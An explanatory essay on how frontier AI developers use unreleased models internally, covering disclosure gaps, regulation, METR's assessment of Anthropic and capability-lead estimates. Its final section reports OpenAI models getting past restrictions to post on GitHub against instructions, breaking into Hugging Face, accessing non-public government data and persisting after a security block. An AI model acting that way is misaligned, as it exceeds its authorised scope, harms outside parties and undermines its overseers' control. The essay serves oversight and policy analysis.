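# Why outsiders see so little of how AI developers use their most capable models internally

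## What internal deployment is and why it leaves so few outside traces

Internal deployment is the use of a working AI model inside the company that built it, while nobody outside the company has access. It matters most at the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models. Staff use these models before customers do, often months before, and some models are never released. By the time a model is released, staff may have written a lot of software with it, run experiments with it and used it to prepare the next model.

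Most of what regulators, academic researchers and reporters know about an internal model is what its developer has decided to tell them, whereas they can learn about a released model in many ways that the developer does not control.

The concern took shape in January 2025 with a short post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The post criticised the practice, which METR's staff had themselves taken part in, of testing a model shortly before release. Such testing comes too late if somebody steals the model first, if an employee misuses it, or if an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself over many steps, such as running code) pursues goals nobody intended while the company is already using it. In April 2025 a team led by researchers at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive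 behaviour, published a much longer study, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). It reviewed more than twenty enacted or proposed legal texts and compared how other industries handle dangerous products before sale. California and New York then passed laws covering internal use, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined how far those laws, the EU's rules and a federal bill would cover it. The point was still not commonplace in October 2026, when Toh (2026) argued for the Brennan Center for Justice, in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

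### From training run to company-wide use

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. Kwon and Casper add that the system must be functioning and performing tasks.

Suppose a company finishes the last big training run of a model called Heron. During *training*, the company adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and Heron does no work for anyone. Over the following week, a dozen staff put Heron through *testing*. They give it coding problems, check whether it would help somebody make a weapon, record the scores and throw the answers away. Then one of the testers asks Heron to repair a fault in the program that schedules the company's experiments, and she keeps the repair because it works. Heron has now done some of the company's work, which is a small instance of *internal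 deployment*.

Within a month, forty researchers use Heron daily. Within two months, the company has given every employee an account and connected Heron to its entire code base, and Heron agents run overnight, launching experiments and sorting data to train Heron's successor. *Release* either comes in month six, when customers get a version of Heron with filters and usage limits, or never happens.

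Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. They also found that OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech-generating model, in late 2022 but opened it to the public only in early 2024. Meta used a system called TestGen-LLM on Instagram and Facebook and kept it entirely in-house.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal deployment as a developer's use of any model for "privileged tasks", whether or not customers can use the model too. These tasks are work that shapes the developer's own research and infrastructure: AI research, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining core systems. The paper argues that the usual definition, which covers only models unavailable to outsiders, would exclude Heron from release day, although the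 copies inside the company would have the same access as the day before. That seems right about risk, but unreleased models are still harder for outsiders to learn about, because once Heron is on sale anyone can at least find out what it can do.

### How the inside version differs

The version of Heron used inside the company and the version sold to customers would share a name and most of their weights, but they could differ a great deal in what they refuse to do and what they can access.

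Developers train public models to decline harmful requests and add content filters on top. For research, they also keep "helpful-only" variants, which comply with whatever the user asks. Kwon and Casper say developers are more relaxed about safeguards internally because the company controls the environment and the users are employees instead of anonymous strangers. Stix and colleagues suspect that developers are also under pressure to leave safeguards out, because safeguards often make a model less capable and the reputational reasons for installing them weaken when no customer is watching. They called their account speculative because outsiders can't see the systems. OpenAI has since confirmed part of their account, disclosing in July 2026 that it had been running guardrail-free versions of its GPT-5.6 Sol model in a test of hacking skills, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments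 have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

Internal and public use also differ in access. Customers reach a model through a metered and logged interface with narrow permissions, while an internal agent may read the company's private code, write to its experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Employees with the right permissions can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every user's request. Even one line in a system prompt can matter. In 2025 the press reported, and an engineer at xAI seemingly confirmed, that the system prompt of xAI's Grok 3 had for a time told the model to ignore sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Because Grok was public, anyone could compare its answers with the news, but outsiders can't do that with an internal model.

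The third difference is the work the models do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in late 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. In June 2026 Anthropic said its Claude models wrote over 80%. The figures may count different things, and "over 80%" does not exclude 90%, but nobody outside the company can check either. Kwon and Casper conclude that internal use feeds into everything the public sees. If Heron's agents prepare the next model's training data, their mistakes in month three may reach customers a year later in a product with a different name.

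### What a release gives away

Once Heron goes on sale, outsiders start learning about it whether or not the company helps. Its name appears in a price list. Independent researchers buy access and run their own tests, users post odd and alarming answers, reporters write about them, and rival firms test the model to see how their own compare. Kwon and Casper contrast this with internal use, which produces no such signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to share.

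Outsiders learn almost nothing about internal deployment unless someone inside the company discloses it. The exceptions are mostly security breaches and accidental leaks. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took details of how its researchers design models, and that in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Regulators can't rely on such incidents. Deliberate disclosures are also sparse. The evidence Stix and colleagues could collect on how long companies keep models in-house came from OpenAI's own announcements, a research paper about Meta's system and a remark by an Anthropic employee to a journalist, all of which came from inside the companies.

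Kwon and Casper name five things about internal systems that governments and the public cannot reliably determine. Each appears below as a question, with the best an outsider can usually do to answer it.

| Question | Model on public sale | Model in internal use only |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems exist? | The developer advertises them | The developer's word, or a leak |
| What can they do? | Anyone with access can run tests | The developer's own test results, if it shares them |
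| How do people use them? | Customers describe it, though incompletely | The developer's account |
| Does the company follow its stated safeguards? | Outsiders can probe refusals and filters, but cannot see office procedures | The developer's account |
| What has gone wrong? | Users and victims complain | The developer's account, unless the harm reaches somebody outside |

The fourth row shows little outside information in either column, because outsiders can examine a released product but learn little from it about whether staff do what the company's safety policy promises.

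The questions are broad, and Charnock and colleagues show what a useful answer might contain: how an internal model's abilities differ from those of the public ones, how long agents run without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to fool the monitoring. They considered asking for the number of internal deployments and how long each had lasted, but set both aside as lower priority. Kwon and Casper put a similar question first. The disagreement depends partly on who is asking. A reader of a company's report learns more from the human-review figure than from a count of internal models, while a regulator who must decide what to inspect needs a list of them. An answer must also reach someone in time to act on it, and someone other than the developer must be able to check it. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders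 will struggle to confirm a report's contents without access to the models and the systems around them.

### Why the questions stay open

Kwon and Casper trace the difficulty to rules that lawmakers modelled on product sales. In that model, a manufacturer develops a product and takes on duties when it sells it, a sequence that fits internal use badly.

The company could be said to have deployed Heron when the tester kept her repair, when forty researchers had it, or when everyone did. A legal duty needs an event to trigger it, and a model can go from experiment to daily reliance without one. Research exemptions make this worse, because a company can describe a system that speeds up the building of its successor as research even though the system is already part of its operations. The California and New York laws refer to models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, but neither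 defines the word.

This reason is weaker than it first appears, because someone has to approve accounts and grant permissions before employees can use a model, and a company can require checks before giving one of those approvals. Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, when it set aside 24 hours for alignment tests (checks on whether a model behaves as its makers intend) before opening the model to wide internal use. An event like that has a date, so a law could refer to it. But the law would miss the narrower use that comes before wide use, so lawmakers would have to choose a threshold. Kwon and Casper discuss two ways of doing that. A rule could be based on function, meaning whether the company relies on the system, whether the system reaches sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. This targets the right thing but depends on what the company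 reports about itself. Or a rule could be based on the computing power a model has consumed in use, which is harder to game but may track danger poorly. Neither is easy, and nobody has yet drawn such a line, but drawing one is an ordinary legislative problem.

The second reason, which is harder to dismiss, is that internal models can keep changing. Public models tend to come in fixed versions because customers want a product that behaves the same way from week to week, but internal models don't have that constraint. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then, throughout February, fine-tunes daily on new data, connects to new tools and works into new routines. By March it may be able to do things the January assessment never covered, even though each change looked too small to report. The company might also have split it into several variants that develop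 separately. Both the American state laws and the EU's code of practice largely leave it to the developer to judge when a change is big enough to matter.

Charnock and colleagues propose a report after every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They borrow the criterion that a change is significant if it undermines the safety argument the company last gave. They admit that such changes may come often enough to tempt developers into rushed or improper reports. Continuous change causes the most trouble for methods that rely on a snapshot. It would affect an observer with standing access to the company's logs much less, which is one reason the nuclear comparison below keeps coming up.

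The last reason is that a regulator normally has to establish that an activity falls under its authority before it can demand information, check it and enforce the rules. To establish authority over an internal model, it needs to know how much computing went into the training, what the model can do and how the company uses it, but it can't demand those facts until it has authority. Kwon and Casper illustrate this with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and even model weights on request, but officials must first know whom to ask. Its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a powerful internal model for years in breach of the duty to take part, and nobody would find out unless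 a whistleblower came forward or the company eventually released the model.

Outsiders can usually tell which companies to watch, because frontier training is expensive and the firms that do it are famous. Even Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that plans to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, announced itself publicly. New York also requires large developers to register, which gives officials a list of names. But registration doesn't reveal which models a developer runs internally, and officials can't look inside the company to find out without first showing grounds, which are hard to establish from outside. Legislatures created this circular problem by writing the powers that way, and a statute that gave officials a standing right to inspect, with no prior showing, would solve it.

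All of this assumes that an internal model stays inside the developer's systems. In the July 2026 test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and tools. A break-in like this leaves evidence on the victim's machines, and the victim is free to talk about it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident in Transformer to an aircraft on a test flight falling on people who were not passengers. But even when a model's actions reach the outside, the public may not quickly learn what happened. In an earlier incident, an unreleased OpenAI model posted benchmark results on the public site GitHub against instructions, and Transformer estimated that at least ten weeks passed before OpenAI gave a public account. An internal failure that affects nobody else, such as an agent quietly spoiling an experiment,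 would leave no outside trace.

### The developers' reasons for secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons for saying little, and critics of internal deployment accept several of them. The most serious is the risk of theft. AI Frontiers estimated in August 2025 that a frontier training run cost close to a billion dollars, which makes a stolen model attractive to a rival state. Stealing an internal model would also put the thief at the frontier instead of several months behind it. METR acknowledges that hiding a model's existence or abilities provides some protection. Descriptions of safeguards are also sensitive because they could help an intruder, or a misbehaving model, evade monitoring. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies can publish how they train their models to behave, since this reveals few weaknesses. Details of how their monitors work may reveal a lot, so they should go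 only to regulators or vetted outsiders, through the secure channels that auditors already use.

Disclosure could also reveal trade secrets. Competitors would learn about a developer's strategy from the share of computing power it gives to internal models, and perhaps learn of a new training run long before release. Seeing a sharp rise in that share might also push them to speed up their own AI research. Stix and colleagues, who want far more oversight than exists, agree that the general public should get only high-level information, partly to avoid fueling an AI race. The dispute is therefore mostly over what regulators and independent evaluators should see. Companies worry about sharing information with them too, since a government office can suffer a breach or fall under a public-records law. Kwon and Casper reply that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already handle confidential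 material, but they acknowledge that it is hard to set up secure facilities and hire expert staff.

Some also argue that a careful developer keeps a model internal for a while, since this gives staff time to find faults and keeps dangerous abilities from the public. AI Frontiers adds that security firms could use the new model during this time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get anything comparable. Stix and colleagues call OpenAI's caution over Voice Engine commendable, and METR thinks testing before release is probably necessary.

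All of that supports a period of testing, but it gives less support to silence about a model already in daily use. The forty researchers who write code with Heron are mainly trying to get their work done rather than test the model. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying reporting by the news site Axios, Anthropic itself holds that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

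An underappreciated objection to disclosure is that a company has a reason not to look too hard at its own practices if it must publish whatever it finds. Charnock and colleagues raise this objection and suggest that reviewers keep their findings confidential in such cases. That probably does encourage candour, but the public then has to trust the reviewer.

### Reactors, drug trials and germs

Regulators in other industries begin oversight before a product is sold. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, where they visit control rooms and read the operators' logbooks. Its *Resident Inspector Program* also places staff at reactors under construction. Federal rules require operators to give NRC personnel unfettered access. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a trial of the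 system began in 1974 and twenty inspectors were sent out in 1978. The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating site had inspectors. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies must likewise send the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing.

The reactor comparison is strongest on the fourth and fifth questions, whether people follow the safeguards and what has gone wrong, because an inspector who is there every day doesn't have to wait for a report. It is weaker elsewhere. A reactor is one large object on one site, while a company can copy Heron, alter it and run it in several data centres in the same afternoon. An inspector would therefore learn little by walking around the offices, and the work would consist of reading logs and permissions, which requires people who understand them.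 The NRC's staff also check plants against federal safety requirements. AI inspectors would have much less to check against because, as Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Transformer, the American state laws set no minimum standard for the quality of a developer's safety practices.

Drug trials are a poor model for a different reason. A drug company accepts early scrutiny because it needs approval to sell its drug, and a trial has a written plan and a start date. A developer that never intends to sell Heron doesn't need such approval, so it lacks that reason to accept scrutiny.

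Dangerous germs may be the closest comparison, and METR used it from the start. Possessing them is hazardous, whatever the owner plans to do. Stix and colleagues describe the American rules, under which a laboratory must register with the health department, submit security, biosafety and incident plans, and undergo a risk assessment by the Attorney General before it may hold a listed agent such as the Ebola virus. A similar list would be harder to write for AI models, because officials knew what Ebola does before they listed it, whereas a developer may discover what Heron can do only by using it.

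The rules for new chemicals are closer to how American law now treats AI. A manufacturer that makes small quantities solely for research does not have to notify the Environmental Protection Agency. It assesses the health risks itself and warns the people who may come into contact with the substance. The exemption ends when the quantity exceeds what research reasonably requires, or when the company puts the substance to another commercial use. A developer that used Heron only to build Heron's successor could go on calling that research indefinitely, so a similar rule for AI would have to rely mainly on the limit on quantity.

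## Internal models that ran ahead of released ones in 2026

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says the model had by then been available inside the company for at least six weeks. In a chart published in November, METR dated an early version of the model to late February, which fits that account.

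Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, but decided against a general release. Nine days later it announced Opus 4.7, which scored lower on the company's own index of abilities. So in late April customers were buying a weaker model than the best one Anthropic had in house. Some of what outsiders knew about Mythos Preview came from a leak describing Capybara, a new tier of models larger and more capable than the Opus line.

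Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, which were already on sale. METR reviewed the report, and a footnote in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that neither the report nor the review applies to Mythos Preview. Outsiders who read both would have learned nothing about this stronger model, which staff had begun using around the same time.

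### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how far internal models ran ahead of released ones comes from METR, whose staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI itself, and whether anything was likely to stop it. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

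Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on headcount and training compute (the computing power used to build models), internal surveys, and records of how much code staff wrote and how much the company spent on running agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. The blogger thezvi reprinted METR's list of this material in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI). But the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. METR also lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so it relied heavily on data from Anthropic.

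METR's main calculation used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they said 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

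That estimate is fairly fragile. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR was more confident that the speed-up did not come from training compute, which Anthropic had not been scaling up any faster than before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, mostly AI that assists researchers rather than working alone, but thought other causes had mattered a lot in late 2025.

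METR's estimate of the speed-up was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). With released models alone, thezvi wrote, one could still argue that abilities jumped once with Mythos Preview and then kept climbing at the old rate. The internal scores make that hard to maintain, but they don't show how much of the change was a jump. The LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well.

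METR labelled the new systems Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and understood that Anthropic used different names internally. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders got partial information about which systems exist and what they can do more than three months after Model 2 finished training. They learned much less about what was driving the speed-up, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

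Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument for redacting the public version, but it doesn't explain why a government office shouldn't read the full text of about 100 pages. thezvi suggested that Congress should subpoena Anthropic to get it.

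An earlier case shows why it matters who sees the private version. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

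Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold, so even the small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have found it much harder to reach that view.

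### How long is a five-point lead?

METR's chart dates each internal model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so the best model inside the company can be compared with the best one outside on any given day. In *If it's not safe for the public*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 24 November 2026, Brinton made this comparison for every day from late February, when the early Mythos Preview appeared, to late September, when Model 4 did. The best internal model led by about 5 points on average. The average lead was 5.4 points when he allowed for a period in which Anthropic had rolled back a model called Fable, and 4.5 in another variant.

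The five-point average lead is Brinton's own calculation. METR's headline findings concern the rate of improvement and don't include an average lead. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 allows a rough check. In it, the company placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above its earlier trend line and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 above it. The two were announced nine days apart, so the line had barely moved, and the gap between the models was a little under five points. Brinton's average therefore seems about right, at least for April.

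The index uses item response theory, which puts results from many tests on one scale. In the same way, if two students sit different exams that share a few questions, a statistician can use the shared questions to work out which exam was harder and compare the students. In the theory's simplest form, the chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b is 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, and it works even when some models haven't been run on every test.

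Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built this way. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to a web summary of the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic combines these with Epoch's public data, but the overlap is small, so a score on one index should not be subtracted from a score on the other. Epoch also found that progress had nearly doubled in speed, but it dated the change to April 2024 and measured the best models from all companies. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so METR was describing a separate, later acceleration at one company.

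Anthropic's documents for Mythos Preview contain the rates needed to convert a lead in points into months. The company fitted one straight line to its models' scores before a chosen release and another to the scores after it. With Opus 4.5 as that release, scores rose by 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 after. The table applies both rates to Brinton's three figures and to a smaller lead that dprkay noticed in the same chart.

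| Lead on Anthropic's index | At 15.5 points a year | At 28.8 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 points (two internal models against public models of the same date) | 1.3 months | 0.7 months |
| 4.5 points (lowest variant of the average) | 3.5 months | 1.9 months |
| 5 points (average) | 3.9 months | 2.1 months |
| 5.4 points (average, allowing for the Fable rollback) | 4.2 months | 2.3 months |

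Suppose Heron scores 165 inside the company while the best public model scores 160. If public models are gaining 28.8 points a year, they will reach 165 in about two months, so insiders are about two months ahead. The four-month figure is how long Anthropic would have needed to make the same gain at its older, slower pace. The two-month figure is a better measure of how out of date the public view is.

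Even the faster rate depends on where Anthropic put the break. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later slope was 67.4 points a year, and a five-point lead would amount to less than a month. That slope probably deserves little weight, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only two months after Opus 4.6. For METR's chart, which includes several later models, dprkay used a slope of about 29, which is close to 28.8.

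The lead also varies around its average. It is widest when a strong new model has just opened to staff and narrowest on the day of a public release. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 had the same dates as public models and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress. Individual scores are also uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on Epoch's public index, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the lead Brinton measured.

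Dating a model from when most employees could use it understates the lead that the people closest to the research had. A few dozen researchers may have had a model for weeks before the rest of the company, and the chart doesn't include those weeks. METR's study covered only Anthropic, so these figures don't apply to OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### What developers say about their own use

Scores don't show what staff do with the stronger models. Outsiders learn about this mostly from figures that the companies define, measure and choose to publish.

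Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 80% of its code refers to merged code, which is code that staff have accepted into the company's shared code base. The share can rise without research getting faster, for example if Claude writes long programs where a person would have written short ones. Anthropic also said that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain, since counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

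Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the eightfold figure implies for research. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025 and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagreed. The quality assumption is the obvious weak point, because Anthropic itself doubts it.

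Anthropic also measures who directs the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure covers work that Claude does under human supervision and that Anthropic rates AL4 on its own scale. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make the ratings, so readers have to trust both the company's scale and a Claude model's judgement of how much Claude did.

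The most dramatic figures come from staff surveys. Anthropic employees who used its strongest internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. These figures came largely from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a person who finishes a task 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to run. Estimates of how much staff productivity speeds up overall progress also vary widely. Anthropic has suggested that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly a 40-fold gain in staff output, while the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought a fourfold gain would speed it up by a factor of about 1.75.

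In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based that assessment on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people still had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

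OpenAI has released more detail than Anthropic about how its agents perform on real work, and the results are less impressive than the test scores. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's internal data with popular forecasts and found that the length of real tasks agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He thinks tests favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong. Anthropic's index has the same bias, which METR listed as a reason its own estimate might be too high. A five-point lead on the index may therefore mean a smaller advantage in real work than it suggests.

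Larger computing budgets also let staff get much more out of a model than most customers can, even on the day it is released. dprkay read a graph published by OpenAI as showing that AI use by a researcher at the 90th percentile had roughly doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 a day. That figure probably uses customer prices, and dprkay guessed that the real cost might be a tenth of it. An outsider could buy the same model once it is on sale, but few would run it on that scale.

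### When caution widens the gap

In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This left customers with GPT-6 Astra while OpenAI had a newer model internally.

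Most safety advocates would want a model held back this way. Whether doing so also widens the gap between internal and public use depends on whether staff keep using the model. OpenAI said that month that it was pausing tool use by its most capable models, so employees may not have got much work out of GPT-6.1 Astra either. But outsiders can't tell from a cancelled release whether a company has also stopped using the model internally.

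Axios reported in November 2026 that unreleased models at both OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the public ones, according to a summary in Business Today. Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Its examples included a research version of Claude that reportedly helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and an OpenAI model that helped generate proofs for hundreds of other problems. Anthropic told Axios it might slow or withhold releases even at a commercial cost, and OpenAI said it had added safety requirements that could delay future models.

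"Far more capable" sounds like more than a two-month lead. Timing could explain some of the difference, since Brinton's average stops in late September and the lead may have grown by November. A modest lead on an index could also matter a great deal for the hardest tasks, where a slightly better system can finish a proof that the previous one could not. Or the people who spoke to Axios may have been thinking of their most striking examples. The published evidence isn't enough to choose between these explanations, and there is no chart like METR's for OpenAI.

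### Allowing only released models in AI research

Brinton proposes that developers be allowed to use a model for their own AI research only if they have released it to the public. He argues that the lag between internal use and release hides progress from everyone else and intensifies the race between developers. He thinks the rule would leave the companies' revenue largely intact and let the United States keep its lead over China, but he doesn't claim it would slow AI development enough by itself.

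The rule would let anyone test the models that were helping to build the next generation, so outsiders would no longer need a leak or an invitation to learn what those models can do. It would also give a company a strong reason to fix whatever was keeping a model off the market, because its own researchers would be waiting to use it.

The trouble is that a company can also end the wait by releasing the model. Under this rule, Anthropic in April 2026 would have had to choose between selling a model with advanced hacking abilities and keeping it from its own researchers. If the lead is worth about two months, keeping it from them would lose Anthropic about two months of progress in its research tools, while a less careful rival released its own model and carried on. Some companies would accept that loss. Others would convince themselves that the model was safe enough to sell, and the danger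 would then reach everyone with an account. Brinton could correctly reply that a company is always free to leave the model unused, but under the rule companies would lose more by being cautious than they do now.

A release also isn't a good test of whether a model is safe for research. METR observed in 2025 that crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys suit products that mainly endanger the customer. A model that is harmless behind a filtered chat window could still do damage with write access to the company's training code. The rule also wouldn't require the company to put the customer's filters on the copies that staff use. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, developers had in many cases not put internal safeguards in place. A company could sell a heavily restricted Heron and use an unrestricted one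 internally, unless the rule required the two to match.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as research. Staff need to use an unreleased model to test it, and some of those tests are themselves AI research. Developers can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. dprkay suggests that learning from Mythos may partly explain why the Opus models have recently improved so fast. If the rule allowed distillation, an unreleased model could keep influencing every product the company sells, but a ban would stop companies from turning a model that is too dangerous to release into a weaker one they could release. Inspectors would still have to find out which model the researchers were using.

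A narrower law could keep much of the benefit of Brinton's rule. It could require the developer to notify a regulator by the time most employees can use a model, and to let outside evaluators test it without putting it on sale. The public would learn less, and the company would lose the incentive to make its models fit for release. But no company would have to sell a dangerous model to keep using it, and officials would hear about a model like Mythos Preview when staff got it rather than six weeks later.

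## OpenAI's incidents of 2026 and how outsiders learned of them

If developers had to tell a regulator whenever they opened a new model to staff, officials would still not know what the model did next. In 2026 OpenAI's models repeatedly acted on other people's computer systems without permission, and the public learned of three of these incidents in quite different ways. In the spring, a model that OpenAI had built for long tasks posted its work on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. In June, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. In July, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills.

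| Event | OpenAI's discovery | First notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased long-horizon model posts to public GitHub, probably by 11 May 2026 | Soon afterwards, since OpenAI quickly closed the post | OpenAI describes none | 20 July, after limited internal use had resumed | OpenAI |
| Agents attack Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July 2026 | 19 July for the intrusion into its own systems, 20 July for the link to Hugging Face | 20 July, after Hugging Face had stopped the attack itself | 16 July by Hugging Face, which did not know the attacker; 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
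| Models access non-public data on Australian government websites, June 2026 | After the Hugging Face attack, on California's account | California's summary gives no date | 16 November at the latest, when California sued | Either OpenAI or a third party; California's summary does not separate them |

OpenAI gave no date for the GitHub post, so the date in the table is counted back from Transformer's ten-week estimate. Hugging Face told the public about the attack on its systems three days after it ended.

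### The post on GitHub

OpenAI disclosed an incident with one of its long-horizon models, which work on their own for hours, days or even weeks, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff had assigned the model to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions ask for entries on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got past restrictions that should have kept it off the public internet, and uploaded a method that worked significantly better than earlier ones.

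OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already read it, and six successive record entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which a company called Prime Intellect was testing on the same benchmark. Opus found the post and built on its method. A rival's model was openly using a discovery by an unreleased OpenAI model, but nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known that anything had gone wrong. To another participant, the post would have looked like a very good entry.

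About two months before the disclosure, OpenAI announced that an internal model, probably the same one, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The announcement did not mention misbehaviour, and if Transformer's estimate is right, it came after the GitHub post.

The July disclosure also described conduct that outsiders had little or no chance of seeing. On one problem, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and kept trying after a security check blocked it. OpenAI paused internal use, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time, and can stop the work and alert the user.

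Staff then replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong. OpenAI said the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and that everything they missed was low severity. In one of those cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI may be right that little was at stake, but it didn't publish how many sessions it replayed or what share of the misconduct got through, so outsiders can't judge how much better the new safeguards are.

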